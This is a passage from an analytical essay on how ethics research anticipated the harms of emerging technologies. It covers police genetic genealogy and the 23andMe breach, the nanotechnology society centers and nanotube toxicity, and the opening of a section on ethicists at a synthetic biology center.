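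5. The team traced the matches' ancestors back to the shared couple, then traced that couple's descendants forward through birth, marriage, death and census records.
6. Six men were about the right age and had lived near the crimes. The DNA suggested that the killer had blue eyes, and only one of the six did. He was Joseph James DeAngelo, a former police officer.
7. Detectives swabbed DeAngelo's car handle and collected a tissue he had thrown away. DNA from both matched the killer's.

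Police arrested DeAngelo in April 2018, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. Early reports credited GEDmatch, but the closest match came from MyHeritage. The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* reports that Rae-Venter did not tell MyHeritage what the upload was for. Steve Kramer, an FBI lawyer, had approved the upload, reasoning that police may go wherever the public goes. The investigators used a false name on GEDmatch.

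### Why one upload exposes a family

To identify DeAngelo, the police needed only a few of his relatives, not him, to have put their DNA on GEDMatch. "Serial killers tend not to put their DNA on GEDMatch," its co-founder Curtis Rogers said in Science News' *Crime solvers embraced genetic genealogy*. DeAngelo's relatives could not consent on his behalf. The law professor Natalie Ram told The Intercept that genetic ties are "profoundly involuntary". People can cut off contact with their families, but a sibling's DNA will still reveal a good deal about them.

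A database can contain relatives of most people in a population even if few people join it. Suppose 1% of a population has joined and everyone has 100 third cousins, which is roughly the number Berghaus gives. The chance that none of a person's third cousins has joined is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The police would have a 63% chance of finding at least one third cousin in the database. This is a simplification, because relatives may influence each other to join and some third cousins share too little DNA to detect.

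In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) estimated from the data of 1.28 million people that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer. With a database of about 3 million people, police could identify virtually any American of European descent, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. Yaniv Erlich was then chief science officer of MyHeritage, which runs one of these databases.

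The 60% figure describes what is possible in theory. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* reports that a third-cousin match may leave investigators with more than 150 people to check and 100 hours of work. Police can also legitimately search only part of the data. In 2023 the two largest companies, Ancestry and 23andMe, together held about 37 million profiles and barred police searches. GEDmatch had about 1.8 million, but one genealogist estimated that only 700,000 of its users had agreed to police searches.

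### The case for the searches

Supporters of the method think it does far more good than harm. Berghaus reports that it has helped clear more than 1,600 cases, and that nearly 300,000 American murders remain unsolved. Kramer argues that it even protects privacy. By his account, the conventional investigation of the Golden State Killer cost about $10 million and put 8,000 people under surveillance without identifying a suspect. The genealogy team spent $217, took 63 days once it had the DNA, and interrogated nobody.

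Kramer's comparison leaves out an earlier attempt that went wrong. In *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?*, Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues (2018) describe how investigators focused on an elderly man in an Oregon nursing home, whom they later cleared, because his daughter had put her data on a genealogy site. Police check a suspect's own DNA before they charge anyone, which should prevent most wrongful convictions but does not keep innocent people from being investigated.

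The public seems to agree with the supporters, at least about serious crimes. In May 2018 Guerrini and colleagues surveyed 1,587 American adults, and 79% supported police searches of genealogy sites. Support was 80% for catching violent criminals but 39% for nonviolent ones. The respondents were online volunteers who were paid 25 cents each, DeAngelo's arrest was recent news, and the questions did not mention false leads. The results led Guerrini and colleagues to ask whether privacy concerns had been "overstated". The ELSI program funded this survey, just as it funded evidence against alarm about distress over test results.

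The legal question is less settled. American courts have generally held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States*, also in 2018, the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of where a mobile phone has been, partly because people can hardly avoid creating them. People can't avoid sharing DNA with their relatives either, so Ram's objection has some force. Ram also thinks that searching everyone in a database violates the rule that a search must target a particular suspect.

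For murder and rape, the benefits of these police searches probably outweigh the harm to relatives, most of whom will never hear from the police. That judgment depends on investigators respecting the limits on searches, which they have not always done. GEDmatch opted all its users out of police searches by default in 2019, but The Intercept found that several genealogists who worked with police had used a loophole to see opted-out profiles. In July 2020 a hacker briefly opened all 1.45 million GEDmatch profiles to police matching, although only 280,000 users had agreed to it. Justice Department guidance, issued in 2019 and still labeled "interim" four years later, reserves the searches for violent crimes, but a US marshal used one to solve an old prison break.

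### The breach and sale of 23andMe

The breach at 23andMe exposed genetic and other personal information about an estimated 6.9 million customers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later accused the company of ignoring warnings that its systems were compromised and of playing down how serious the breach was.

In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, which put its customers' data up for sale along with its other assets. That July, the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the company's assets for $305 million (Stempel, 2026, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*). The purchase included customers' genetic data and saliva samples. Customers may have found this buyer more reassuring than a stranger, but they did not choose it. GINA would not have stopped a life insurer from using genetic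 results.

Most of the legal claims ended in modest payments. On July 7, 2026, a bankruptcy judge approved $46.75 million for victims (Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026)). That is less than $7 for each person whose data was exposed, but the people who claimed may receive more because the fund covers only American customers' claims. Forty-two state attorneys general settled separately for $18 million.

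California had sued on its own in May. On July 10 the same judge ruled that 23andMe's reorganization plan barred the state from seeking money, though it could still ask for other remedies. The two sides nevertheless agreed on $6 million in October (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*). The settlement, which still needed the court's approval when Bonta announced it, would preserve customers' right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. Deletion protects customers from later breaches or sales, but it can't recover data that has already been exposed, and it doesn't affect the data of relatives who stay in the database.

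### Who came close

The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Topical Bibliographic Resource* (2021), a list of work on DNA identification that the program funded, credits its researchers with anticipating the "general ethical quandaries" of identifying people through their relatives' DNA well before the ancestry testing industry existed. The list shows that the program took forensic DNA seriously. The program helped pay for a National Academy of Sciences report on the subject in 1992, and in 1993 a Department of Energy grant supported an article proposing privacy rules for DNA databanks.

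The most relevant grant began in 2003. NIH gave the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics $381,800 in the first year for workshops on forensic DNA. The plan covered 19 issues, including "partial matches" and their effects on relatives. That March, a drunk man in southern England had killed a truck driver by dropping a brick from a footbridge, and police eventually found him through a partial match with a close relative in the national offender database.

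The grant led to 22 publications, most of them in 2006, and two from that year are especially relevant. In one, the pathologist Frederick Bieber and two colleagues warned that "genetic surveillance would thus shift from the individual to the family", a line that Reason's *Guilt By Association* quotes. The other, *Family Ties* (Greely, Riordan and colleagues, 2006), examined the use of offender databases to catch offenders' relatives. Its notes list the earlier discussions, including a single paragraph from 1999 by Eric Juengst, the program's former director. Both papers identified the central ethical problem 12 years before DeAngelo's arrest, but the databases they discussed belonged to the police.

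In *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013), a study from outside the program, a team led by Erlich identified nearly 50 people using the anonymous genomes of men who had volunteered for research. Fathers usually pass on both their Y chromosome and their surname, so the team looked up each man's Y-chromosome markers in public genealogy databases to find a likely surname, then combined it with details such as age and state. A defense graduate fellowship and a research center at Tel Aviv University funded the work.

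Amy McGuire, an ethicist who worked on that study, made the closest forecast. Baylor College of Medicine's *Public databases can threaten privacy of research participants* reports McGuire's view that police might link crime-scene DNA to a distant relative in a genealogy database. Police did almost exactly that five years later. McGuire had held ELSI grants for other work, but the program did not fund this study.

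| | Who would search | Whose DNA they would search | ELSI funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 1989 | Criminal justice system | Not stated | Yes |
| The two papers of 2006 | Police | Offenders, to find their relatives | Yes |
| Surname study of 2013 | Anyone with internet access | Hobbyists, to find research volunteers | No |
| McGuire's comment in 2013 | Police | Hobbyists, to find their distant relatives | No |
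| DeAngelo's case in 2018 | Police | Hobbyists, to find their distant relatives | – |

If a search without relatives' consent counts as a harm, the 1989 list and the two 2006 papers are all partial hits, though the papers came much closer to describing it. The 23andMe breach is also a partial hit, because the list includes control of genetic information but nothing about a hacked company or a bankruptcy sale.

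In 2008 California adopted a policy that allowed searches for relatives in its offender database only as a last resort, as Winton, Serna and St. John (2018) report. The policy addressed the kind of search that people had already recognized as a problem, and it did not cover searches of a public genealogy site. Genealogy searches also changed the fairness problem. Henry Greely, the lead author of *Family Ties*, considered most objections to searching offender databases weak, but he was uneasy that Black Americans are overrepresented in them. Customers of consumer tests are typically white and well off, so genealogy searches expose a different group of families. Guerrini and colleagues suggest that these searches might offset the racial imbalance in police databases.

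The surname study led two NIH institutes, including the genome institute, to move some demographic details about research volunteers out of public view. The change covered only those volunteers, since NIH controlled that collection but not GEDmatch.

### Why the mechanism was hard to see

In 1989 a person's DNA data would normally have been in a hospital, a laboratory or a government office. It was natural to ask what those institutions owed to patients, volunteers and suspects, and a funder like NIH could influence some of them through its rules on grants and consent. Genealogy sites had no comparable gatekeeper. People bought their own tests and published the results, and two hobbyists, one of them a retired businessman, created GEDmatch. Sonoma Index-Tribune's *How unlikely family history website transformed cold cases including NorCal rapist investigation* describes both as surprised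 by how police used it.

The mechanism also needed cheap tests, websites for sharing the results, and millions of people looking for relatives. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that combination in 1989, so Collingridge's dilemma excuses the original list. The excuse is weaker by about 2012. *Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples* (Henn, Hon and colleagues, 2012) studied distant cousins among 22,757 customers of 23andMe. Joanna Mountain, a co-author, had also worked on *Family Ties*. The program had funded a paper on genetic ancestry tracing in 2002, under a different grant from the forensic workshops. Its grantees had therefore studied both parts of the problem, but apparently separately.

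Amateur genealogists, who already used DNA to find adoptees' parents and anonymous sperm donors, were the people best placed to combine them. The plan for the 2003 grant was to bring together ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, forensic experts and representatives of prisoners, but it did not mention genealogists. Patients' groups had been a great help at the program's 1991 conference on family studies, and a few amateur genealogists might have been as helpful at the forensic workshops, at least by the late 2000s.

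## Nanotechnology: imagined futures, toxic particles and public opposition

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices by controlling matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. When the United States started a large research program in 2000, some people feared that self-copying machines would get out of control. Others expected a public revolt like the one against genetically modified crops, or worried that very small particles would damage people's lungs. The machines have not appeared and the revolt did not happen. The worry about particles was well founded, although the evidence that some of them can cause cancer comes from animals.

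The government also paid for two centers to study nanotechnology in society. The larger one aimed to make society better at dealing with whatever came, and did not claim to predict harms. That aim is sensible, but it makes the center's success hard to measure.

### The 2003 law and its money

Scholars did little to start research on nanotechnology's social effects. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, searched academic indexes and found almost no interest in nanotechnology among social scientists during the 1990s. The promise to study these effects came from the government, which borrowed the idea partly from the genome program but funded it less generously. In the first four years, the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent about $10 million on such research, less than 0.4% of the $2.7 billion that federal agencies spent on nanotechnology.

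In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston 2010) lists the law's four main requirements on social questions. The government had to run a research program on them, and NSF's large nanotechnology centers had to address them. Laboratories had to integrate social concerns into their research, and the public had to have a regular say. The integration requirement was new. The genome program's scholars had worked apart from the scientists, and the congressional staff who drafted the law saw this as a failing. One of them told Bennett and Sarewitz that integration was "common sense."

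Some of the law's other provisions came from ordinary bargaining. Senate staff wanted a single large center partly because they thought a university in South Carolina, the home state of the committee's senior Democrat, could win it. A House Democrat supported the bill in return for the language on citizens' panels. Another passage, reflecting one representative's concerns, directed researchers to consider the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". AI has since overtaken people at many tasks, but with software and conventional chips rather than the molecular machines people were then debating.

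NSF planned one center costing about $13 million but split the money between two. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) received $5 million. Both centers won renewals and ran until 2016. Davies (2011), in *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*, puts Arizona State's second grant at $6.5 million, and the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024) puts the total cost of both centers at more than $23 million. By 2016 the federal government had spent $24 billion on nanotechnology, according to UCSB's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, so the two centers had cost about 0.1% of that. NSF also gave smaller grants to scholars elsewhere.

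Research on health and environmental safety had a separate and much larger budget. In *How social science should complement scientific discovery*, Berube (2018) writes that spending on "societal" questions grew to more than 5% of the federal nanotechnology budget including safety research and public outreach, but was no more than 1% without them. Berube, a communication scholar, had worked on some of the earliest of these grants. The safety money went to places such as Rice University, which opened a center in 2001, and later to teams led from UCLA and Duke.

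This division affected what the Arizona center studied. The center had proposed four themes: privacy and security, human enhancement, health and safety, and economic fairness. It dropped the last two when NSF awarded it less than half of the money it had asked for. Fairness later returned in a different form, but health and safety did not. The Santa Barbara center kept a group that studied risk and worked with toxicologists.

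### Machines, spies and better humans

The most dramatic forecasts came from people whom no ethics program had funded. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He thought they would let people "remake our world or destroy it", but he considered the danger manageable. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, disagreed in a 2000 *Wired* article. He pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas one self-copying robot can become many, and he proposed giving up some lines of research. Novelists had also taken up similar ideas, and Bennett and Sarewitz count at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000.

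Mikhail Roco, who directed the federal program, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley strongly opposed Drexler's ideas, and many scientists argued that such machines were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that scientists denied uncontrollable self-replication was possible because admitting it would have made Joy's proposal reasonable, and they could not accept that proposal. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and the scientists could still have been right about the chemistry even if they had this motive.

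Nobody has built an assembler, so on present evidence Joy's warning is a false alarm. But some of the people who took assemblers seriously in the 2000s expected them to take 20 to 50 years, and the shortest of those estimates are only now running out. The nanotechnology that people can buy is in food packaging, electronics, solar cells and cosmetics. Optimists also overestimated the technology. *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities* (McCray, Mody and colleagues, 2016) reports that colleges trained "nano-technicians" for an industry that has created far fewer such jobs than its promoters projected.

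The forecast of invisible surveillance was slightly more accurate, but at best partly right. People imagined "smart dust", sensors too small to notice, and as late as 2016 UCSB described microscopic spying devices as far along in development. People have since lost a good deal of privacy, but mostly because of phones, cameras and databases. Arizona had retired its theme on privacy and security within its first five years.

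Human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to give healthy people new or greater abilities, received more sustained attention. In 2008 the Arizona center held a National Citizens' Technology Forum on it. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, seventy-four people at six sites answered a questionnaire, read a background document that the organizers had vetted, talked in person and online, wrote a report at each site, and then answered questions again. Guston, who directed the center, thought this showed that ordinary people could make "discerning judgments" about an emerging technology. He may be right, but most of the technologies they discussed have not arrived.

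### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that much of this discussion rested on a trick of grammar. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that open with a technology that might be possible one day ("If machines could read signals directly from the brain...") and continue with a consequence ("...then they would threaten the privacy of our thoughts"). The consequence sounds urgent, so the reader begins to think about how to protect private thoughts, as if the threat already existed, and forgets to ask whether anyone can build the machine.

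His clearest example concerns life extension. It is fair to ask whether withholding immortality would be like murder if people ever had the means to provide it. Some advocates went further and suggested that anyone who questions the research today is letting people die. That is true only if the research has a real chance of success, which the advocates had not shown.

Nordmann accepts some conditional claims, such as "If global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water," because they lead people to ask about present conditions, in this case whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it. He also accepts philosophers' thought experiments, since nobody takes them for forecasts.

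He gives three reasons to avoid speculative ethics. First, it rests on the assumption that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature permit. Second, it uses up ethical concern, which is scarce. Third, it is unintelligible, because people cannot imagine themselves as a different kind of being and can only picture higher scores on functions such as memory or strength. The third reason is the least convincing, because someone can think sensibly about a drug that doubles memory without imagining a new human nature.

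The argument about scarcity is better, and *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) develops it. Six years earlier, other scholars had complained that ethics was lagging behind the science. By 2009 there was a journal called *NanoEthics* and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought too many of them were about the far future. Ethicists worried about mind-reading devices while mostly ignoring deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter mood and even personality. They discussed future diagnostic tests but gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

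In one book on nanoethics, the editors had defended speculation by arguing that its scenarios were so disruptive that even a remote possibility deserved thought. They believed that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the other work the same people could have done. They also noticed that promoters of nanotechnology were often the first to ask for ethical debate, because serious discussion of a technology's dangers makes its promises more believable.

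Arizona's choice of themes seems to support them, since the center kept human enhancement and dropped health and safety. But toxicologists elsewhere had far more money than the center did, so the public effort as a whole was less distorted than a reader of *NanoEthics* might have supposed. Brain implants have also advanced further than Nordmann's tone suggests. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University decoded words that paralyzed volunteers with implants only imagined saying, and treated mental privacy as a practical problem. The technique requires brain surgery and a cooperative patient, so it is still far from the covert mind-reading that some ethicists had imagined.

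### The revolt that did not come

In the late 1990s European shoppers turned against genetically modified food, supermarkets withdrew it, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years. Supporters of nanotechnology feared the same reaction. In 2003 three scholars at the University of Toronto, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer, wrote that the only way to avoid a moratorium on nanomaterials was to "immediately close the gap" between the science and its ethics. The ETC Group, an activist organization that had helped lead the campaign against modified crops, had begun writing about nanotechnology in 1999.

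Fear of a public revolt probably did more to secure funding for social research than fear of any particular harm. Bennett and Sarewitz read the 2003 law as a response to the public debate that followed Joy's article, and perhaps as a sign that Congress had learned from disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, though they add, "Or perhaps not." Nordmann and Rip say more bluntly that research on nanotechnology's ethics was meant partly to build trust and anticipate objections.

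Campaign groups called for moratoria, and protesters disrupted a series of public meetings on nanotechnology in France in 2009 and 2010, but the broad public revolt that had been predicted did not follow. According to Berube, early surveys found that the public knew very little about nanotechnology, and later ones found that people were less concerned about its specific uses than about many other risks.

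Public engagement is unlikely to explain why the predicted opposition did not appear, because few people took part. The Arizona forum involved 74 citizens, and the center's monthly science cafés in Phoenix drew 40 to 50 people. A separate NSF network sent demonstration kits to more than 300 science museums and must have reached many more people, but the public knew too little about nanotechnology to have been won over by learning about it.

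Differences between the products are a more likely explanation. Genetically modified crops came from a few large companies that campaigners could oppose, and they offered shoppers little benefit. Nanomaterials are used in products as varied as sunscreens, coatings and electronics, and many buyers do not know they are there. The Santa Barbara center's research fits this explanation, since it found that acceptance depends on the benefits people see, the particular application, and whether they trust the source of information about risks.

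The calm may not last. Berube warns that surveys and focus groups are poor at predicting, and opinions about something unfamiliar could change quickly after an accident. The Santa Barbara researchers also misjudged what people would worry about. When they brought members of the public together to discuss medical and enhancement technologies, they expected concern about medical risks, but UCSB reports that participants cared more about whether rich and poor would share the benefits and dangers fairly, and whether there would be fair procedures if something went wrong. Researchers looking only for opposition to technology would have missed these concerns.

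### Nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes are tiny hollow cylinders of carbon, light and extremely strong. Some are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibers. In 1998 the journal *Science* ran a news item headlined "Nanotubes: The Next Asbestos?" Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering raised the same possibility in a joint report in 2004. The warning was public before either American center opened.

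The reasoning came from decades of research on asbestos. Immune cells normally swallow particles that reach the lungs and carry them away. They cannot swallow a fiber much longer than themselves, and the failed attempts cause lasting inflammation. Long fibers also get stuck in the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. On this account, the danger depends more on a fiber's length, stiffness and durability than on what it is made of.

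In 2008 a team led from the University of Edinburgh, including Craig Poland and Ken Donaldson, tested the idea in mice. They injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavity, which has the same kind of lining as the cavity around the lungs, and compared the effects with those of asbestos and ordinary carbon particles. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas (clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove), much as long asbestos fibers did, but short or tangled nanotubes had not.

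The experiment supported a precise warning about one shape of nanotube, and manufacturers could use that warning to choose a safer product. It lasted only a week, so it could not show whether nanotubes cause cancer. It also did not show that workers would inhale enough long fibers to face a significant risk. A Japanese experiment published in 2016 addressed the cancer question. Rats breathed a long, stiff type of nanotube called MWCNT-7 for two years, and more of them developed lung cancer than rats that breathed clean air.

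Official classifications have mostly distinguished carbon nanotubes by shape. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It had no data on cancer in exposed people, and it found too little evidence to classify other carbon nanotubes. In 2022 a scientific committee of the EU's chemicals agency went further and recommended treating certain long, rigid tubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled.

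The science is still unsettled for titanium dioxide, a white pigment also made as nanoparticles for sunscreen. The EU classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, but producers sued. In August 2025 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that annulled the classification, because the experts behind it had not properly weighed a key study in rats. The decision concerned the quality of the assessment and does not establish that the powders are safe.

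American protection for workers who handle nanomaterials is mostly voluntary. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workplace air contain no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic meter, but employers are not legally required to follow its recommendations. In 2025 the government sent layoff notices to most of the institute's staff, though it later withdrew many of them. Several agencies also share responsibility for nanomaterials, including those for food, the environment and consumer products. At the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's 2024 workshop, Arthur Daemmrich of Arizona State said that testing could not keep up with an increasingly complex chemical environment.

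As it was closing, the Santa Barbara center published findings that showed a weakness in this system. People in the nanomaterials industry thought the materials were fairly risky, but did not distinguish much between them and strongly disliked regulation. According to UCSB, the center concluded that workers were at significant risk and that the government probably needed to go beyond voluntary measures. The findings were useful because they identified who was in danger and explained why the industry was unlikely to solve the problem alone.

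The forecast about particles was the best of those made about nanotechnology, but it is too early to call it correct. Nobody has shown that nanotubes have caused cancer in a person, although the hazard has been shown in animals. If nanotubes behave like asbestos, workers first exposed in the 2000s might not fall ill until the 2030s or later. If few of them do, part of the reason may be that early warnings led companies to enclose their equipment.

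Most of that credit would go to toxicologists. Berube complains that health and safety dominated the field and left little money for justice or economics. But the safety researchers were working on the danger with the strongest evidence, and companies could learn from their findings what to change. Even at Arizona, some of the most practical work concerned safety. The center helped doctoral students in science add a chapter on social questions to their dissertations, and one of these was about how nanomaterials escape from commercial products.

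### Preparation instead of prediction

The Arizona center would have objected to being scored on its forecasts. Its approach began with *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002), which proposed that social scientists study a technology while scientists are still developing it. They would look at similar past cases, map who was researching what, track public and press opinion, and help scientists and others consider their choices. Earlier technology assessment had mostly advised legislatures about inventions that already existed.

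Guston and Sarewitz did not think this required prediction. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still save lives. They preferred small decisions that people could correct as they learned more. In the same paper they called technological development "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". By 2010 anticipatory governance had become the Arizona center's main goal, so Guston had evidently changed what he meant by the term.

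*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the term in its newer sense, as a broad capacity to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". That last phrase nearly restates Collingridge's dilemma. Guston divides the capacity into foresight, public engagement and integration, and insists that the three belong together. Integration means close work between social scientists and laboratory scientists. He derives "anticipation" from Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand, and says that it is not a synonym for "predict", "expect" or "foresee". His center wrote several plausible futures for people to discuss, without claiming that any would happen.

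Guston also answered the charge of neglecting the present, writing in 2013 that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. If people discuss only technologies that already exist, the companies and funders who planned them will have made the important choices alone.

Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, agrees that people should prepare but denies that they need images of the future to do it. Firefighters who train for a plane crash at a nuclear plant are preparing for an accident in the world they know, where planes have crashed before. But people in a world transformed by new technology will have different values, he argues, so it is presumptuous to judge their technology by our values. He also thinks that looking ahead can make people overlook the present. His example is fracking, an old method of extracting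 oil and gas that surprised policymakers who expected the newest science to determine the future of energy. The Santa Barbara center studied fracking only after it had become a public controversy.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Nordmann was happy for people to imagine other societies and judge whether they would want them, provided nobody called them the future. Guston wanted people to discuss several futures without believing in any of them. In practice, both might give a group of citizens the same story about brain implants to discuss.

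They differ more over which scenarios deserve funding, and here Guston's distinction between anticipation and prediction is weaker. A center cannot write a scenario for every conceivable technology, so it has to choose the plausible ones. That choice is a modest forecast, as Croy's objection to Collingridge would suggest. Guston concedes that the idea of plausibility was underdeveloped, and his center held an international workshop on it in 2009. Arizona's choice of human enhancement over particle safety was partly a prediction about what would matter.

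### Can anyone test a capacity?

If anticipation is not prediction, a wrong scenario does not count against the center, but failing to have the effects described in its award abstract could. The abstract, reproduced on Grantome, says the center's model can "signal emerging problems" and guide research toward desirable outcomes and away from undesirable ones.

The center did collect evidence on some of them. Scenario workshops brought researchers together with people who might use or regulate their work. After a workshop on a device for detecting disease before symptoms appear, the scientists changed the focus of their research. Another project placed ten doctoral students in a total of 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia, where the students discussed research decisions with the scientists as the work went on. Guston reports that scientists became more aware of the social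 side of their choices and that some changed their laboratory practice. Anticipatory governance is supposed to produce these results, but Guston was describing his own center, and the changes in practice were not necessarily improvements.

A larger assessment followed in 2013, when researchers sent a survey to all 798 people in the center's database, including anyone who had attended even one meeting or event. A little over half replied, and 80 of them gave longer interviews about what the center had achieved. In *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) set out to judge the center by its own goals, asking whether it had made scientists and their institutions more reflective and more responsive to society, and whether it had produced good scholarship.

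Those are the right questions, but the method could not answer them. Everyone in the survey had some connection with the center, so there was no comparison group of similar scientists who had never dealt with it. The interviewers chose people who had been active in the center for more than a year, and such people were likely to think well of it. Guston also co-wrote the assessment.

Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, used publication records, which are less easily biased in the center's favor. The center produced more than 10% of the papers on social issues in nanotechnology and received 14% of the citations, including self-citations. Its researchers wrote papers with colleagues in 29 American states and 22 countries. This is good evidence that the center helped to create a community of scholars, but citation counts don't show whether that community made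 laboratories or regulators any better prepared.

Berube, writing after 25 years in the field, is much harsher. He says social scientists seldom had a significant impact on the laboratory sciences. They spoke last at conferences, after most of the scientists had gone home, and joined large grants as "window dressing" or to assess the results. He partly exempts Arizona, crediting it with highly creative work and some of the most productive research on how social and laboratory scientists cooperate. His judgment rests on experience, not a systematic study, but unlike the center's staff, he had no obvious reason to defend the center's record.

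The center's evaluators chose measures on which it could hardly have failed. A fairer test of a capacity would look at how people respond to a surprise. Suppose a funder had chosen 20 of 40 similar laboratories at random and placed a social scientist in each. When the mouse study appeared in 2008, outside observers could have checked which laboratories switched to shorter nanotubes or improved their ventilation, and how soon. If the 20 had acted no faster than the rest, that would have been evidence against the center's claim. Such a trial would not measure everything Guston hoped for, such as better public debate, but it would show that the claim is testable.

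The aim has since broadened further. In 2022 Nelson, Selin and colleagues, including Guston, described it as the "democratic alignment of innovation with societal needs and values". The goal is worthwhile, but almost any public meeting could count as progress toward it unless someone defines failure beforehand.

The capacity also had to last, and Guston warned in 2010 that it needed large, long-term funding. Eight years after both centers closed, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office held its workshop partly to rebuild the connections between federal nanotechnology and social science. The organizers spoke of "reinvigorating" the old network. Few of the ten social scientists they invited specialized in nanotechnology, but this doesn't prove that the network had collapsed, because they wanted newcomers. The organizers also noted that scholars had taken what they learned from nanotechnology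 to other fields, including synthetic biology and AI.

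## Synthetic biology: ethicists inside a research center

Synthetic biology is the attempt to engineer living cells by combining standard genetic parts according to a design. A typical product is a yeast or bacterium given about a dozen extra genes so that it makes a drug, a fuel or another chemical.

When NSF funded a large synthetic biology research center in 2006, it required the biologists to include scholars who would study the social side of the work. Those scholars wanted to influence research while it was happening, much as Congress had wanted for nanotechnology. Their leader lost his post in 2010 and resigned the next year. Other people first raised the best-known warnings about the field.

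### A condition of the grant

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led by the Berkeley chemical engineer Jay Keasling, joined laboratories at Berkeley, Harvard, MIT and two other universities. It aimed to make biology easier to engineer and to share its materials and know-how openly. This combination raised security concerns after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to *Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett 2012). NSF liked the proposal but would not fund it until Keasling added a "social implications" component, though neither side had a clear idea of what that meant.

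Stephen Maurer, a lawyer, was the component's first leader. He wanted a way to monitor "experiments of concern", and he wanted synthetic biologists to vote on rules for dealing with companies that make DNA to order, including checks for sequences from known pathogens. Most of the people involved thought the ideas reasonable but disagreed sharply over who should set the rules. In June 2006 Keasling and his colleagues took the proposals off a conference agenda at the last minute without telling Maurer, and nobody voted. Campaigners disliked the plan because it let the field regulate itself, which more than 30 organizations had objected to in an open letter that May.

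Keasling then invited Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, and Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist, to share the job. Oye took policy and Rabinow took ethics, with the help of Gaymon Bennett, a student who had worked as a bioethicist. They called their division Human Practices.

### The case for working beside the biologists

Rabinow and Bennett thought the genome project's ethics program had worked too far from the laboratory and too late, and in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* (2007) they proposed that ethicists collaborate with biologists instead. Governments were paying for synthetic biology to get medicines, fuels and security, so a biologist who chose what to build was already making a decision about society. Ethicists who waited to study the consequences would be too late to influence that decision. They also could not settle it beforehand with fixed rules, because the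 research would keep changing direction. Ethicists therefore had to be present while the biologists were deciding, and both sides had to be willing to change how they worked.

Rabinow and Bennett wanted to judge the work by whether it helped people flourish, as well as by whether a design functioned. They called the practical tools for this "equipment" and gave informed consent as their example. After the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, a national commission started from the claim that people have a right to decide for themselves. It combined that claim with outrage at the abuse and a resolve to prevent more of it, and produced a set of rules for researchers. Rabinow and Bennett hoped to produce something comparable for synthetic biology.

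Rabinow and Bennett's picture of the genome program is a little unfair, since its conferences on family studies had changed how researchers recruit relatives. But putting ethicists inside a laboratory is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because they may notice a problem while the design is still easy to change. This works only if the biologists listen, and Rabinow and Bennett had no way to make them listen.

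### Two accounts of the breakdown

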